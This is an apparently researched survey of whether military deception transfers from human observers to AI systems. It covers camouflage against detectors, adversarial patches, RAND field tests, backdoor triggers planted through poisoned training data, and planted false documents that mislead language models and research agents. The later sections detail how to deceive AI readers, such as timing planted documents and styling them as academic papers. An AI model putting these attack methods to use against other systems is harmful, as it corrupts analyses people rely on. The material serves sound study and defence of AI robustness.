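Training on synthetic camouflage recovered a little under half of the overall loss without making the detector worse on ordinary vehicles. Even the black bars helped, so part of the original problem was that the detector had been trained on too few partly hidden vehicles. The score on multi-spectral covers fell at first because the editing model could not draw them convincingly. When Stein and colleagues tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of images and used more of its output, the score rose to 79.8. A new kind of cover may therefore lose some of its value once the enemy has a few good photographs of it.

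These were mostly close-up pictures taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible, so the results don't show how often the detector would overlook a distant vehicle. It mainly had trouble telling one tank or howitzer from another. There were no human observers, so it's unclear whether people would have confused the same types. The uncamouflaged photographs are still an important control, because without them a tester could credit the camouflage with errors that the detector would have made anyway. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian pictures may do poorly on military vehicles in general.

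Some researchers build networks specifically to detect camouflaged objects. *Camouflaged object detection via context and texture-aware hierarchical interaction* defines the task as identifying objects that resemble their surroundings in colour, texture and shape. Early programs relied on hand-chosen features, such as edges or motion, and often did badly in complex scenes. Ordinary neural networks also struggled. *MirrorNet* (2020) gives examples of camouflaged objects that the leading networks of the time missed, and suggests that such networks may be fooled just as people are. Its network also processes a mirror image of the scene, because a second view may break the illusion.

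Later networks learn from large collections of camouflage images. In *GreenCOD*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 4,040 images and tested it on two other sets, of 2,026 and 4,121 images. One of the authors works at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, and the paper lists finding camouflaged equipment and personnel among the uses. The network outputs a map of how likely each part of the picture is to belong to a hidden object. An army could use such a network to mark places that deserve a closer look, even if an ordinary detector had found nothing there.

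How well a net or a mottled suit works against an enemy's AI detector depends heavily on the detector's training data. People also get better at finding camouflage with practice, but an army can send one retrained detector to every unit at once.

### Texture and shape

A well-known experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues seems to imply a deeper difference between people and networks. It used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. People tend to go by the shape, but *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, typically choose the texture in 70–80% of these pictures. If military detectors did the same, a decoy with a perfect outline and the wrong surface might fool an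 analyst but not the software.

But the test has faults. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of its pictures were hard for people to recognise, in some cases because the texture obscured the shape. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and agreement about the textures was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scoring also ignored any answer outside a short list. If a network's first choice was "rabbit" and its second "cat", and only "cat" was on the list, the test recorded "cat".

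The replacement test uses separate pictures of clear shapes and clear textures. The network ranks all its possible labels for each picture, and the correct one earns 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The averages of these marks are the network's sensitivity to shape and its sensitivity to texture, from which Kim and colleagues calculate a preference:

texture preference = texture sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

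ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of larger models trained on far more images, had a shape preference.

However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still finds that standard image networks rely mostly on texture, and that guiding their training with language shifts them markedly towards shape. It uses the older, mixed kind of picture, so some of the same objections may apply. By late 2026, it was no longer safe to say that networks in general rely on texture, especially those trained with language.

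The results of the vehicle experiment fit this pattern. Its detector accepts text prompts, and its earlier training included language. Branches and nets, which break up a vehicle's outline, lowered the detector's score the most. Multi-spectral covers, which change the surface but leave the shape largely intact, lowered it by only about 11 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers could find photographs of only four vehicle types under such covers.

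These findings suggest different outcomes for camouflage nets and painted decoys. A net disturbs both texture and shape, so it should lower the score of almost any detector that has not trained on nets, as it did in the experiment. An aircraft painted on a runway has the right outline but a flat surface. A network that relies on texture should reject it more often than a person would, while one that relies on shape might accept it.

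An inflatable tank has roughly the right shape and paint. The sheen of the fabric, the seams or a sagging barrel can reveal that it is a dummy, but only in a fairly close picture. From far enough away, neither people nor detectors can see these details, so the dummy should fool both. Close up, a network sensitive to texture might do better than a hurried analyst. But a detector can only give labels it has learned. If nobody has trained it to recognise inflatables, the odd surface can lower its score for "tank" but can't make it report a dummy. None of these studies tested a painted aircraft or an inflatable tank, so these two predictions remain guesses.

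### Illusions and hidden figures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, make different mistakes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 27 classic optical illusions. In one, two discs of equal size look unequal to people because larger discs surround one and smaller discs surround the other. The researchers asked each model both whether the discs were the same size and whether they were different sizes, and counted it as right only if it answered both questions correctly. GPT-5 got 91.7% of the original illusions right.

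When the researchers altered the pictures so that the correct answer changed, for instance by making the discs really differ in size, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 4.5%. It mostly kept giving the old answer, although people can readily see such changes. This weakens the earlier result as evidence that a trick can fool people without fooling a machine.

Sun and colleagues also removed the parts of each picture that create the illusion, such as the surrounding discs. On these simpler pictures, the same kind of alteration reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore had some trouble judging sizes and angles in general, but the familiar illusion roughly doubled the drop in accuracy. They conclude that GPT-5 was recalling the textbook answer. When they told it to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on altered size illusions but fell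 by 84 points on the originals.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 67.9% on the original pictures and 27.6% on the altered ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 45.5% to 50.7%. Some small models had difficulty even without the illusion. A result for one vision-language model is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

The surrounding discs cause the human error, whereas GPT-5's error comes from its memory of a famous picture. GPT-5's behaviour still resembles the reliance on expectations that Heuer described in analysts. Unlike a simple detector, a vision-language model may interpret a picture using strong expectations. It is less clear that a deceiver could exploit them, because few military scenes are as familiar as a textbook illusion.

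Hidden figures fool the models but rarely fool people, the opposite of the result for the original illusions. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) hid numbers, words, shapes and animals in fields of coloured dots and other small shapes, like the plates opticians use to test for colour blindness. Ten people averaged 88.4% across nine tasks, such as counting or naming the hidden shapes. GPT-4o, the best model without special training, scored 20.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.7% when the figures were plain silhouettes, so the difficulty lay in separating the figure from its background.

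Training changed this result even more than it did for vehicles. After the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 10,800 pairs of plain and hidden figures, its average score rose from 6.9% to 61.0%. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

### Real and dummy vehicles

The simplest test of whether deception transfers from people to AI would be to show people and an AI detector the same pictures of real and dummy military vehicles and compare their errors. There seems to be little or no published work of this kind, though armed forces may have run such tests and kept the results secret.

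A Czech field trial tested camouflage and decoys on people but not on AI. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues report that 23 military students searched a training range for six objects roughly 180 to 360 metres away. Two were decoy mortars, one made from a black plastic tube and the other from logs. The others included real mortars, one of them under grass, and a vehicle under a net. The students began with the naked eye and then used instruments such as binoculars, a thermal scope and a drone, for up to three minutes each. They noted what they thought each object was and how confident they were. An operator flew the drone by hand, and no software analysed its pictures. Running a detector on the same footage would have allowed a comparison between people and AI.

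The camouflage experiments can't fill this gap, because a detector that misses a man in a mottled suit may still reject a rubber tank. To judge a decoy, a tester needs to know how often the detector reports real vehicles and how often it reports dummies. Suppose it reports 90% of real launchers and 80% of dummies. The likelihood ratio of a report is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so a report raises the probability that the object is real from 80%, as in the earlier launcher example, to only about 82%. If the detector reported 9% of dummies, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to about 98%. No public figures show which case is closer to the truth.

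### Still pictures and single cameras

All the tests of image models used still pictures, and the detector processed even the film of the walker one frame at a time. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* notes that movement gives away even well-camouflaged objects to both people and machines. The static tests therefore probably overstate how well camouflage works. They probably also overstate how well dummies work, because dummies may stay in one place for days while real vehicles come and go.

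The tests also narrowed what the models had to look for. The Dutch researchers set their detector to report only people, the animal study supplied the name of the species, and the vehicle detector had been trained on every vehicle type in its test. An army may know that it is looking for rocket launchers but not whether any are there, and the enemy may have a type that is missing from the training data. The Dutch researchers tested only one algorithm, and they caution that what deceives one may not deceive another.

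The models also did not combine photographs with data from any other sensor. The vehicle experiment therefore did not measure how well multi-spectral covers hide heat, which is one of their main purposes. In the same kind of test, an inflatable tank's lack of engine heat would not help a model recognize it as a dummy. Tests with a single camera are therefore likely to understate how useful these covers are and overstate how convincing dummies are.

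## Laboratory tests of deception designed for machines

Camouflage made for human eyes lowers a detector's score as a side effect. Researchers have also tried to lower the score directly, by using a detector to compute patterns that make it fail. In digital images, such a pattern can hide an aircraft almost completely from the software, though people still see it. Printed patterns have been much less effective against real cameras. A pattern designed to fool both software and people blends in less well than one designed only for people.

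### How a computed pattern works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation so that a model misreads it. The calculation resembles training in reverse. Training changes the model's numbers to suit the pictures, whereas here the model stays fixed and the picture changes. The attacker's program works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would lower the score for the correct label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe the usual limit, which is that no pixel may move by more than a small amount, ε, on a scale from 0 to 255:

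new pixel value = old pixel value + a change between −ε and +ε

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect if they all move a network's detection score in the same direction. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and a small change to any one of them raises or lowers the score by 0.00005. Random changes mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.005. If every change lowers the score, the total drop is 0.5, enough to take a detection from 0.9 to 0.4. Real networks combine pixels in more complicated ways, but the example shows why a computed pattern can change the score far more than the same amount of random noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reproduce a well-known case in which a change too small to notice makes a network label a panda as a gibbon.

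An army can't normally alter the pixels in an enemy's camera, so military research concentrates on adversarial patches, which a deceiver can print and place on or near an object. To compute a patch, the designer pastes it into many pictures at different sizes, angles and brightnesses, and searches for the pattern that gives the lowest average score. The patch can be conspicuous. One of the best known made networks report a toaster, though a person sees only a gaudy sticker.

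### What the attacker has to know

Calculating the altered pictures requires a model, and a deceiver rarely has the enemy's. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the U.S. research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, then attacked it with five levels of knowledge about the network. At the highest level, called a white-box attack, the attacker had an exact copy of the network. At the other levels, the attacker had to build a substitute, compute the altered pictures on that, and hope they also worked on the original. An attack is called black-box when the attacker knows neither the training data nor the design.

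| What the attacker knows | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the trained numbers | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the ignorant attacker made the network nearly useless. A pattern that fools one model often fools another because models trained for the same task on similar pictures learn many of the same cues. Elsayed and colleagues cite experiments in which patterns also fooled networks with a different design or different training pictures, and even a different kind of algorithm. A pattern computed to fool five models at once is also more likely to fool a sixth, presumably because its effect can't depend on the quirks of any one model.

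RAND's figures probably understate how much an attacker is hampered by not knowing the target model. The attacker's substitute model was trained on the same uniform collection of pictures as the target, and the attacker could change every pixel. But when the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures, to imitate an attacker with different sensors, the target's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. Keeping a model secret seems to give limited protection against this sort of attack, though these results don't establish whether anyone could paint the altered pattern on a lorry.

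### Patches seen from above

Large aircraft are hard to cover with nets, and a net may leave the outline recognisable. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) proposed hiding them from detection software instead. If the software misses an aircraft, the operator may never receive the picture, so it wouldn't matter that a person could easily see the aircraft. The team, which included members of TNO and the Dutch defence ministry, computed patches against the YOLOv2 detector and pasted them into 850 satellite and aerial images. As a control, they used same-sized patches of random noise, which they compare to a camouflage net. The table shows average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. The score without patches is 100 because the researchers treated the detector's own results on those images as correct.

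| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, and the small patch was a tenth. About half of the large patch's effect came from covering part of the aircraft, while nearly all of the small patch's effect came from its pattern. A less colourful version of the small patch, which would attract less attention from people, worked much less well. When the researchers shrank the large patch to the small size, its advantage over random noise fell from 47 points to about 24. They didn't put a printed patch on a real aircraft, but they expected a similar effect.

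Bright patches are also easy for software to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a second detector to look for ten existing patches, including the Dutch ones, in satellite images. It scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false reports. Van Etten then designed 24 new patches, many of them semi-transparent, for buses, cars, lorries and vans in drone footage. On average they lowered the vehicle detector's score from 0.55 to 0.38, but a patch detector scored 0.68, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector had scored without patches. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best and were the easiest to find.

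The 24% figure depends partly on a weak vehicle detector, which scored only 0.55. The patch detector also scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two exceptions, both black-and-white patches, and one of these lowered vehicle detection more than any other patch in the set. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the ten patches used to train the patch detector. If so, a defender could catch them by adding similar patches to the training data, but an attacker could then try something else.

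The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) tested how well adversarial patches work as the camera moves. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, note that most earlier work treated patches in only two dimensions, and propose a way to measure how well a patch keeps working as its 3D pose changes. A flat patch takes up less of the picture as the camera moves further to one side. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, report that a patch's size in the picture was the main factor in its success. Patches computed to work at any rotation were less effective at each individual rotation. These limits matter more in war than in a laboratory because a deceiver can't choose where the enemy's drone flies.

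### Fooling the eye and the detector together

A patch that hides a vehicle from software can draw a soldier's attention to it. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), most of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, tried to avoid this in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*. Their method covers a computer model of a person with a texture made in two stages. The first stage matches the texture's colours as closely as possible to the background. The second changes the texture to lower a detector's score, with a penalty for straying from those colours.

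The team tested it on 500 simulated pictures for each of three landscapes. The colour mismatch in the table is the average squared difference between the person's pixels and the background's, so a lower number should mean better blending.

| Scene | Person detected, blending only | Person detected, both stages | Colour mismatch, blending only | Colour mismatch, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
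| Winter valley | 73% | 25% | 252 | 327 |
| Forest | 69% | 24% | 169 | 299 |
| Desert | 30% | 10% | 118 | 525 |

The detector had found the uncamouflaged person every time, so blending alone, the aim of traditional camouflage, already reduced detection somewhat, and in the desert it accounted for most of the reduction. The second stage made the detector fail much more often, but the colours matched the background less well. In the desert, the mismatch more than quadrupled, though it was still well under half that of the uncamouflaged person. When Sun and colleagues varied the penalty on colour changes, they found a trade-off between fooling the detector and matching the background.

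The method also worked unevenly against detectors it had not targeted. YOLOv5 found the camouflaged person in 13% of desert pictures and Faster R-CNN in 77%. The study used no human observers, so the claim that the camouflage fools human eyes is based entirely on the colour measure. A person might easily spot a figure whose average colours are right but whose pattern looks odd.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, March 2026) reported much stronger results with more natural-looking patterns. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory funded the work and supplied two of its authors. The researchers trained an image-editing model to repaint the vehicle in a photograph, either to match its immediate surroundings or to resemble something common in that kind of scene. For example, the model makes a boat on a lake look like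 water and a car in a car park look like trees. They then trained the model further to make a detector miss the repainted vehicle.

Average precision fell from 86–98 to 11–28, depending on the detector and the pictures. Against detectors the method did not target, it fell to 11–40. When vision-language models were asked whether a picture contained a vehicle, their correct answers fell from about nine in ten to between one and three in ten. Fang and colleagues also ran two patch methods for comparison, one of them published in 2025, and these left the scores between 74 and 97. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, but the difference is large.

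Repainting without the extra training left the scores between 53 and 92. This is the experiment's closest test of ordinary camouflage, and it agrees with the earlier results. Making an object blend in to the human eye lowers a detector's score, but usually by much less than a pattern computed to lower it.

It is less clear that the vehicles would fool people. Participants chose which of three methods best matched a vehicle to its reference area, and preferred the new method in 53% of choices for immediate surroundings and 85% for scene objects. But they already knew where the vehicle was, so their choices are weak evidence of whether an analyst would overlook it. The physical test used only 15 images, projected onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. The detector missed every vehicle, but a detection counted only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.948 or 0.806, depending on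 the set of pictures. Some of the missed vehicles may have scored as high as 0.5 or 0.7, and an operator using a lower threshold might have caught them.

In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a pattern hides vehicles from a detector when a crew has to be able to apply it. An unrestricted pattern hid a net 96% of the vehicles that the detector would otherwise have found. The most practical pattern, which used five fixed colours in squares of about 15 centimetres and left the windows clear, hid only 13%. The gap was smaller in a second set of more realistic simulated pictures, where the unrestricted pattern hid 70%, the practical one 45%, and random coloured squares 20%. Reshaping the vehicle's body also worked well, but only with changes that the researchers considered too large to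 be practical.

### Patterns for machines shown to people

If people and networks use some of the same cues, a pattern computed to mislead networks might mislead people slightly too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They altered pictures to make ten networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. Viewers saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing noise, and pressed a button to choose between two animals. As a control, some pictures carried the same alteration upside down, which adds the same amount of clutter but spoils the effect on networks.

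People made more mistakes with the working alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of this design. They acknowledge that the pattern may have caused some of the increase by covering important parts of the picture. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control.

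They then ran three larger experiments, each with almost 400 people and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. In some trials the picture showed something else, so neither answer was right. The alterations were weaker, at most 16 steps on the scale of 255. People still chose the version that networks rated more cat-like roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

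This is good evidence that people and networks share some cues, but the effect on people is far too small to hide a tank from an analyst. An alteration that can completely change a network's answer shifts only a few human choices in a hundred, and only when people must choose between two nearly identical pictures.

Other researchers have tested whether people can guess the machine's mistake, which is different from making it themselves. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that 87% of subjects picked the network's wrong label more often than chance, even when the attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the border. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the broader conclusion. In its experiments, agreement between people and the network fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers, and people often seemed to make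 educated guesses from features such as colour.

Elsayed and colleagues also observe that patterns that work on many models, or from many angles, sometimes start to look to people like the thing they imitate. The toaster patch looks somewhat like a toaster, and a cat image altered to pass for a computer from several viewpoints developed computer-like features. This matters for deception because a deceiver who doesn't know the enemy's model needs a pattern that works on many. At the extreme, the safest way to make unknown software report a toaster may be to show it something that looks like a toaster, which is how an ordinary decoy works. But Elsayed and colleagues offer these cases only as clues, and many patterns that transfer between networks still mean nothing to people.

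### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also use data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later makes errors the attacker wants. In one version, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. The model learns to associate the mark with the false label, which makes the mark a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model still handles pictures without the mark normally, so a routine test on clean pictures will not reveal the problem.

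Drenkow and colleagues describe an early case in which a trigger made a network read a handwritten digit as one higher than it was. Their own team at APL put a trigger that worked on a physical object into a common object detector. When a bull's-eye pattern appeared with a person, the detector reported a teddy bear. It labelled people correctly without the bull's-eye, and the pattern had no effect on other objects.

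Because the model has learned the trigger, the mark can be an everyday design that an analyst might not find suspicious, instead of a garish computed patch. But the attacker has to supply the finished model or influence the training data, for instance with dummies that fool the people who label the pictures. Drenkow and colleagues think it is a legitimate concern that someone might buy or download a model that already has a backdoor. Their article shows that a physical trigger is possible, but gives no success rate or results for distance or viewing angle. The camera would still have to be close enough to pick out the bull's-eye.

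### RAND's assessment of use in the field

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to U.S. military systems than academic research implies. Its main evidence was an outdoor test in which researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet in desert and scrub. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors being tested, which favored the attacker. In digital tests, the patches had reduced detection almost to zero.

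Outdoors, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Even at 100 feet, in the example RAND published, the detectors still picked up the Jeep but reported it as two objects instead of one, which might have caught an operator's attention. Two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, so this was not a test of good military software. RAND estimated that at real surveillance distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, too large to use on anything that moves.

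RAND also calculated that a patch with a 99% success rate would fail once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to track the vehicle. This assumes that failures in successive frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the time between failures could be much longer.

RAND's objection about distance still stands until someone paints a vehicle and photographs it from the air, even though the study's references end in 2022 and Fang and colleagues have newer results. Each pixel in their aerial photographs covers 12.5 centimetres, so a car is only about 36 pixels long. But they enlarged the photographs more than fourfold before editing them, so the computed camouflage may contain detail that a camera at that height could not record.

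In tests on audio, simpler methods worked better than a computed attack. The researchers tried to stop software from identifying speakers of Mandarin, which it normally did with 82% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70% with the computed attack, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed attack was designed for transcription software. It could make such software transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", with no audible change to the recording. The attack failed when the researchers played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio.

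They found a similar pattern with radar. In a simulation, placing metal corner reflectors, an old device that returns a bright echo, on vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on examples with reflectors brought the score back to 56. RAND expects retraining to counter computed patterns too, so a pattern might work only once if the defender notices it. Noticing is hard, though, because an attack that hides something leaves no report to check.

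RAND recommends combining sensors, because a printed patch doesn't affect radar. But it warns against relying on a simple majority vote, since two sensors can fail together. The study didn't cover decoys, so RAND's doubts about hiding don't show that false targets would fail. RAND also points out that a transmitter able to put false information into a radar image could fool both the software and the analyst. An army with such a transmitter would have no reason to settle for a pattern that fools only the software, though it would need to track the enemy's sensor very accurately.

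## Experiments with false reports, planted documents and language models

Much of Fortitude relied on false reports that double agents sent and German officers read, compared and summarised. Language models now do some of this reading, so it matters whether a text that deceives people also deceives the models. Recent experiments show that false documents often mislead language models, which also share several of the habits that Heuer described in analysts. But people and models respond to partly different features of a text, and researchers have rarely tested both on the same false reports.

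### What makes a document convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on each side. They gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then asked for a one-word answer. Repeating this with many opposing passages gave each passage a score:

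win rate = times the model gave the passage's answer ÷ times the passage appeared

The researchers then edited the passages. Earlier research had found that people give weight to scientific references and a neutral tone, but adding these left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, so forged references would not have helped deceive these models. The win rate rose substantially when a passage began "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself.

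The five models, however, dated from 2023. They also had little chance to judge a source, because Wan and colleagues had removed web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the text provided. The researchers compared the results with older studies of people instead of testing people on the same passages.

In later studies, naming the source clearly affected models' answers. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 models two contradictory tables about an invented person, building or event, and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the same claim shifted models' answers much more when the researchers attributed it to human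 experts than to friends or other language models. In some experiments in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), the name of the source completely outweighed the content.

Style also seems to matter more than it did in 2024. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, programs in which a language model plans its own searches, reads the results and writes a report. They planted documents supporting a false conclusion. The final report endorsed that conclusion 61% of the time when the documents looked like academic papers, 53% for blogs, 44% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the documents to prestigious institutions rather than obscure ones raised the rate by about 15 percentage points, so forging letterheads and footnotes may help deceive this kind of system.

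Repeating a claim can make language models favour it over one from a more credible source. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice, under the same user name, all 13 models favoured it over a single table from a government agency. When the user's table appeared only once, with two users named above it, the models still favoured the government's table. The models were therefore responding to the repeated text, not to an additional source. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate because they have seen it before. Instructing the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. These were open models that had to answer without first working through the problem, so stronger systems may be less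 vulnerable.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models directly with people in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply was convincing. The models' agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with one another considerably more, which suggests that a text written to persuade one model has a fair chance of persuading another.

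Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. New material and confident wording helped persuade people, whereas replies that shared more of the original post's vocabulary were more persuasive to the models, which fits the earlier finding about relevance. Claims of expertise were more persuasive to the models than to people. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of the people and 24% of the models, but only about 60 replies were of this kind. The low overall agreement is also hard to interpret, since a person asked to guess how a stranger reacted might not do much better.

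Models can also be less sensitive than people to a label. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Some comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average when they had no author label, and 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human. The models' ratings hardly varied with the label. This doesn't conflict with the experiments on government agencies and experts, because these labels indicated only whether the author was human, not the author's rank or expertise.

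The same written argument can sway both people and language models. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, and the models' ratings were more sensitive to them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models chose products and other items described in machine-written prose more often than people did. If this also holds for intelligence reports, a deceiver might fool a machine reader more easily by having a language model write the forgery.

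### Heuer's habits in language models

Unlike a simple detector, a language model reads each document in the context of others. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, showed several classic human biases. One was anchoring, in which an initial number, even an arbitrary one, pulls later estimates towards it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports anchoring in most tests of six open models, though its strength varied greatly between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that none of the several remedies tested eliminated anchoring, though step-by-step reasoning reduced it the most.

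Confidence also affects anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and shifted toward it when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. Heuer thought that analysts, too, were most open to suggestion when the evidence was ambiguous. A planted estimate should therefore have the most influence on a question the model can't answer well by itself.

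Models also show a weak reluctance to revise their answers. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that had given an answer were less likely to change it if they read the confirming documents before the contradicting ones. The difference for Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, was 3.5%, which is small compared with the effect Heuer described in people shown blurred pictures.

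Late evidence had much more influence on research agents. Zhu and colleagues introduced false documents at different stages, and the final report endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the agent had them from the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before it wrote the report. Later searches could displace an early document, but the agent did no more searches after the last one arrived. Human analysts cling to first impressions, so a planner would want to give them the false story early. With these agents, the best time was just before they wrote the report, though an outsider could seldom choose that timing.

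*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) describes a language model whose confidence did not properly reflect the unreliability of the evidence. This is similar to analysts' excessive trust in fairly reliable sources.

These results make it hard to argue that machines in general lack human biases, but the pattern of bias still differs from the human one. *Just Be Human* (2026) gave people and models a set of tests for cognitive biases and trained a program to tell them apart by their answers. The program scored 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even against a system designed to imitate human survey-takers. A deception planner can expect a language model to have biases, but can't assume that they will be as strong as those of the officer it replaces, or appear in the same situations.

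### Detecting lies

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises research showing that people are poor judges of whether someone is lying. They assume that others are telling the truth unless something arouses their suspicion. Police officers do not do significantly better than anyone else. Structured interviewing and scoring methods can raise accuracy to around 70%.

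Language models have not done much better. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, judged people's truthfulness. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends. Michigan State University (2025) describes the studies as having more than 19,000 AI participants, but these were all one model playing different characters, so the results are weak evidence of how other models would do.

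*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that four other models, much like people, tended to judge statements true when given a simple prompt. Larger models had the same tendency and were not notably more accurate.

A person and a model can be equally accurate but fall for different lies. Suppose each accepts 55 of the same 100 lies. The number that fool both could be anything from 10 to 55, and would be about 30 if their mistakes were unrelated. To measure transfer, researchers would have to report this overlap as well as the two averages.

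These studies also apply more to interviews than to intelligence analysis. An analyst with a suspicious report can check it against other reports instead of relying on its wording. AI research agents can do this too, so tests of planted documents are more relevant.

### One false document among true ones

No published benchmark seems to test a model acting as an intelligence analyst with planted reports. The closest is *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks with invented business records. In one task, an agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record contains the answer, but the agent can work it out by combining certificates, delivery schedules and arrival logs. A second set of records leads to the same supplier. The researchers ran each task twice. In the second run of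 this one, they kept all the original records and added a short trade-press review that named the wrong supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
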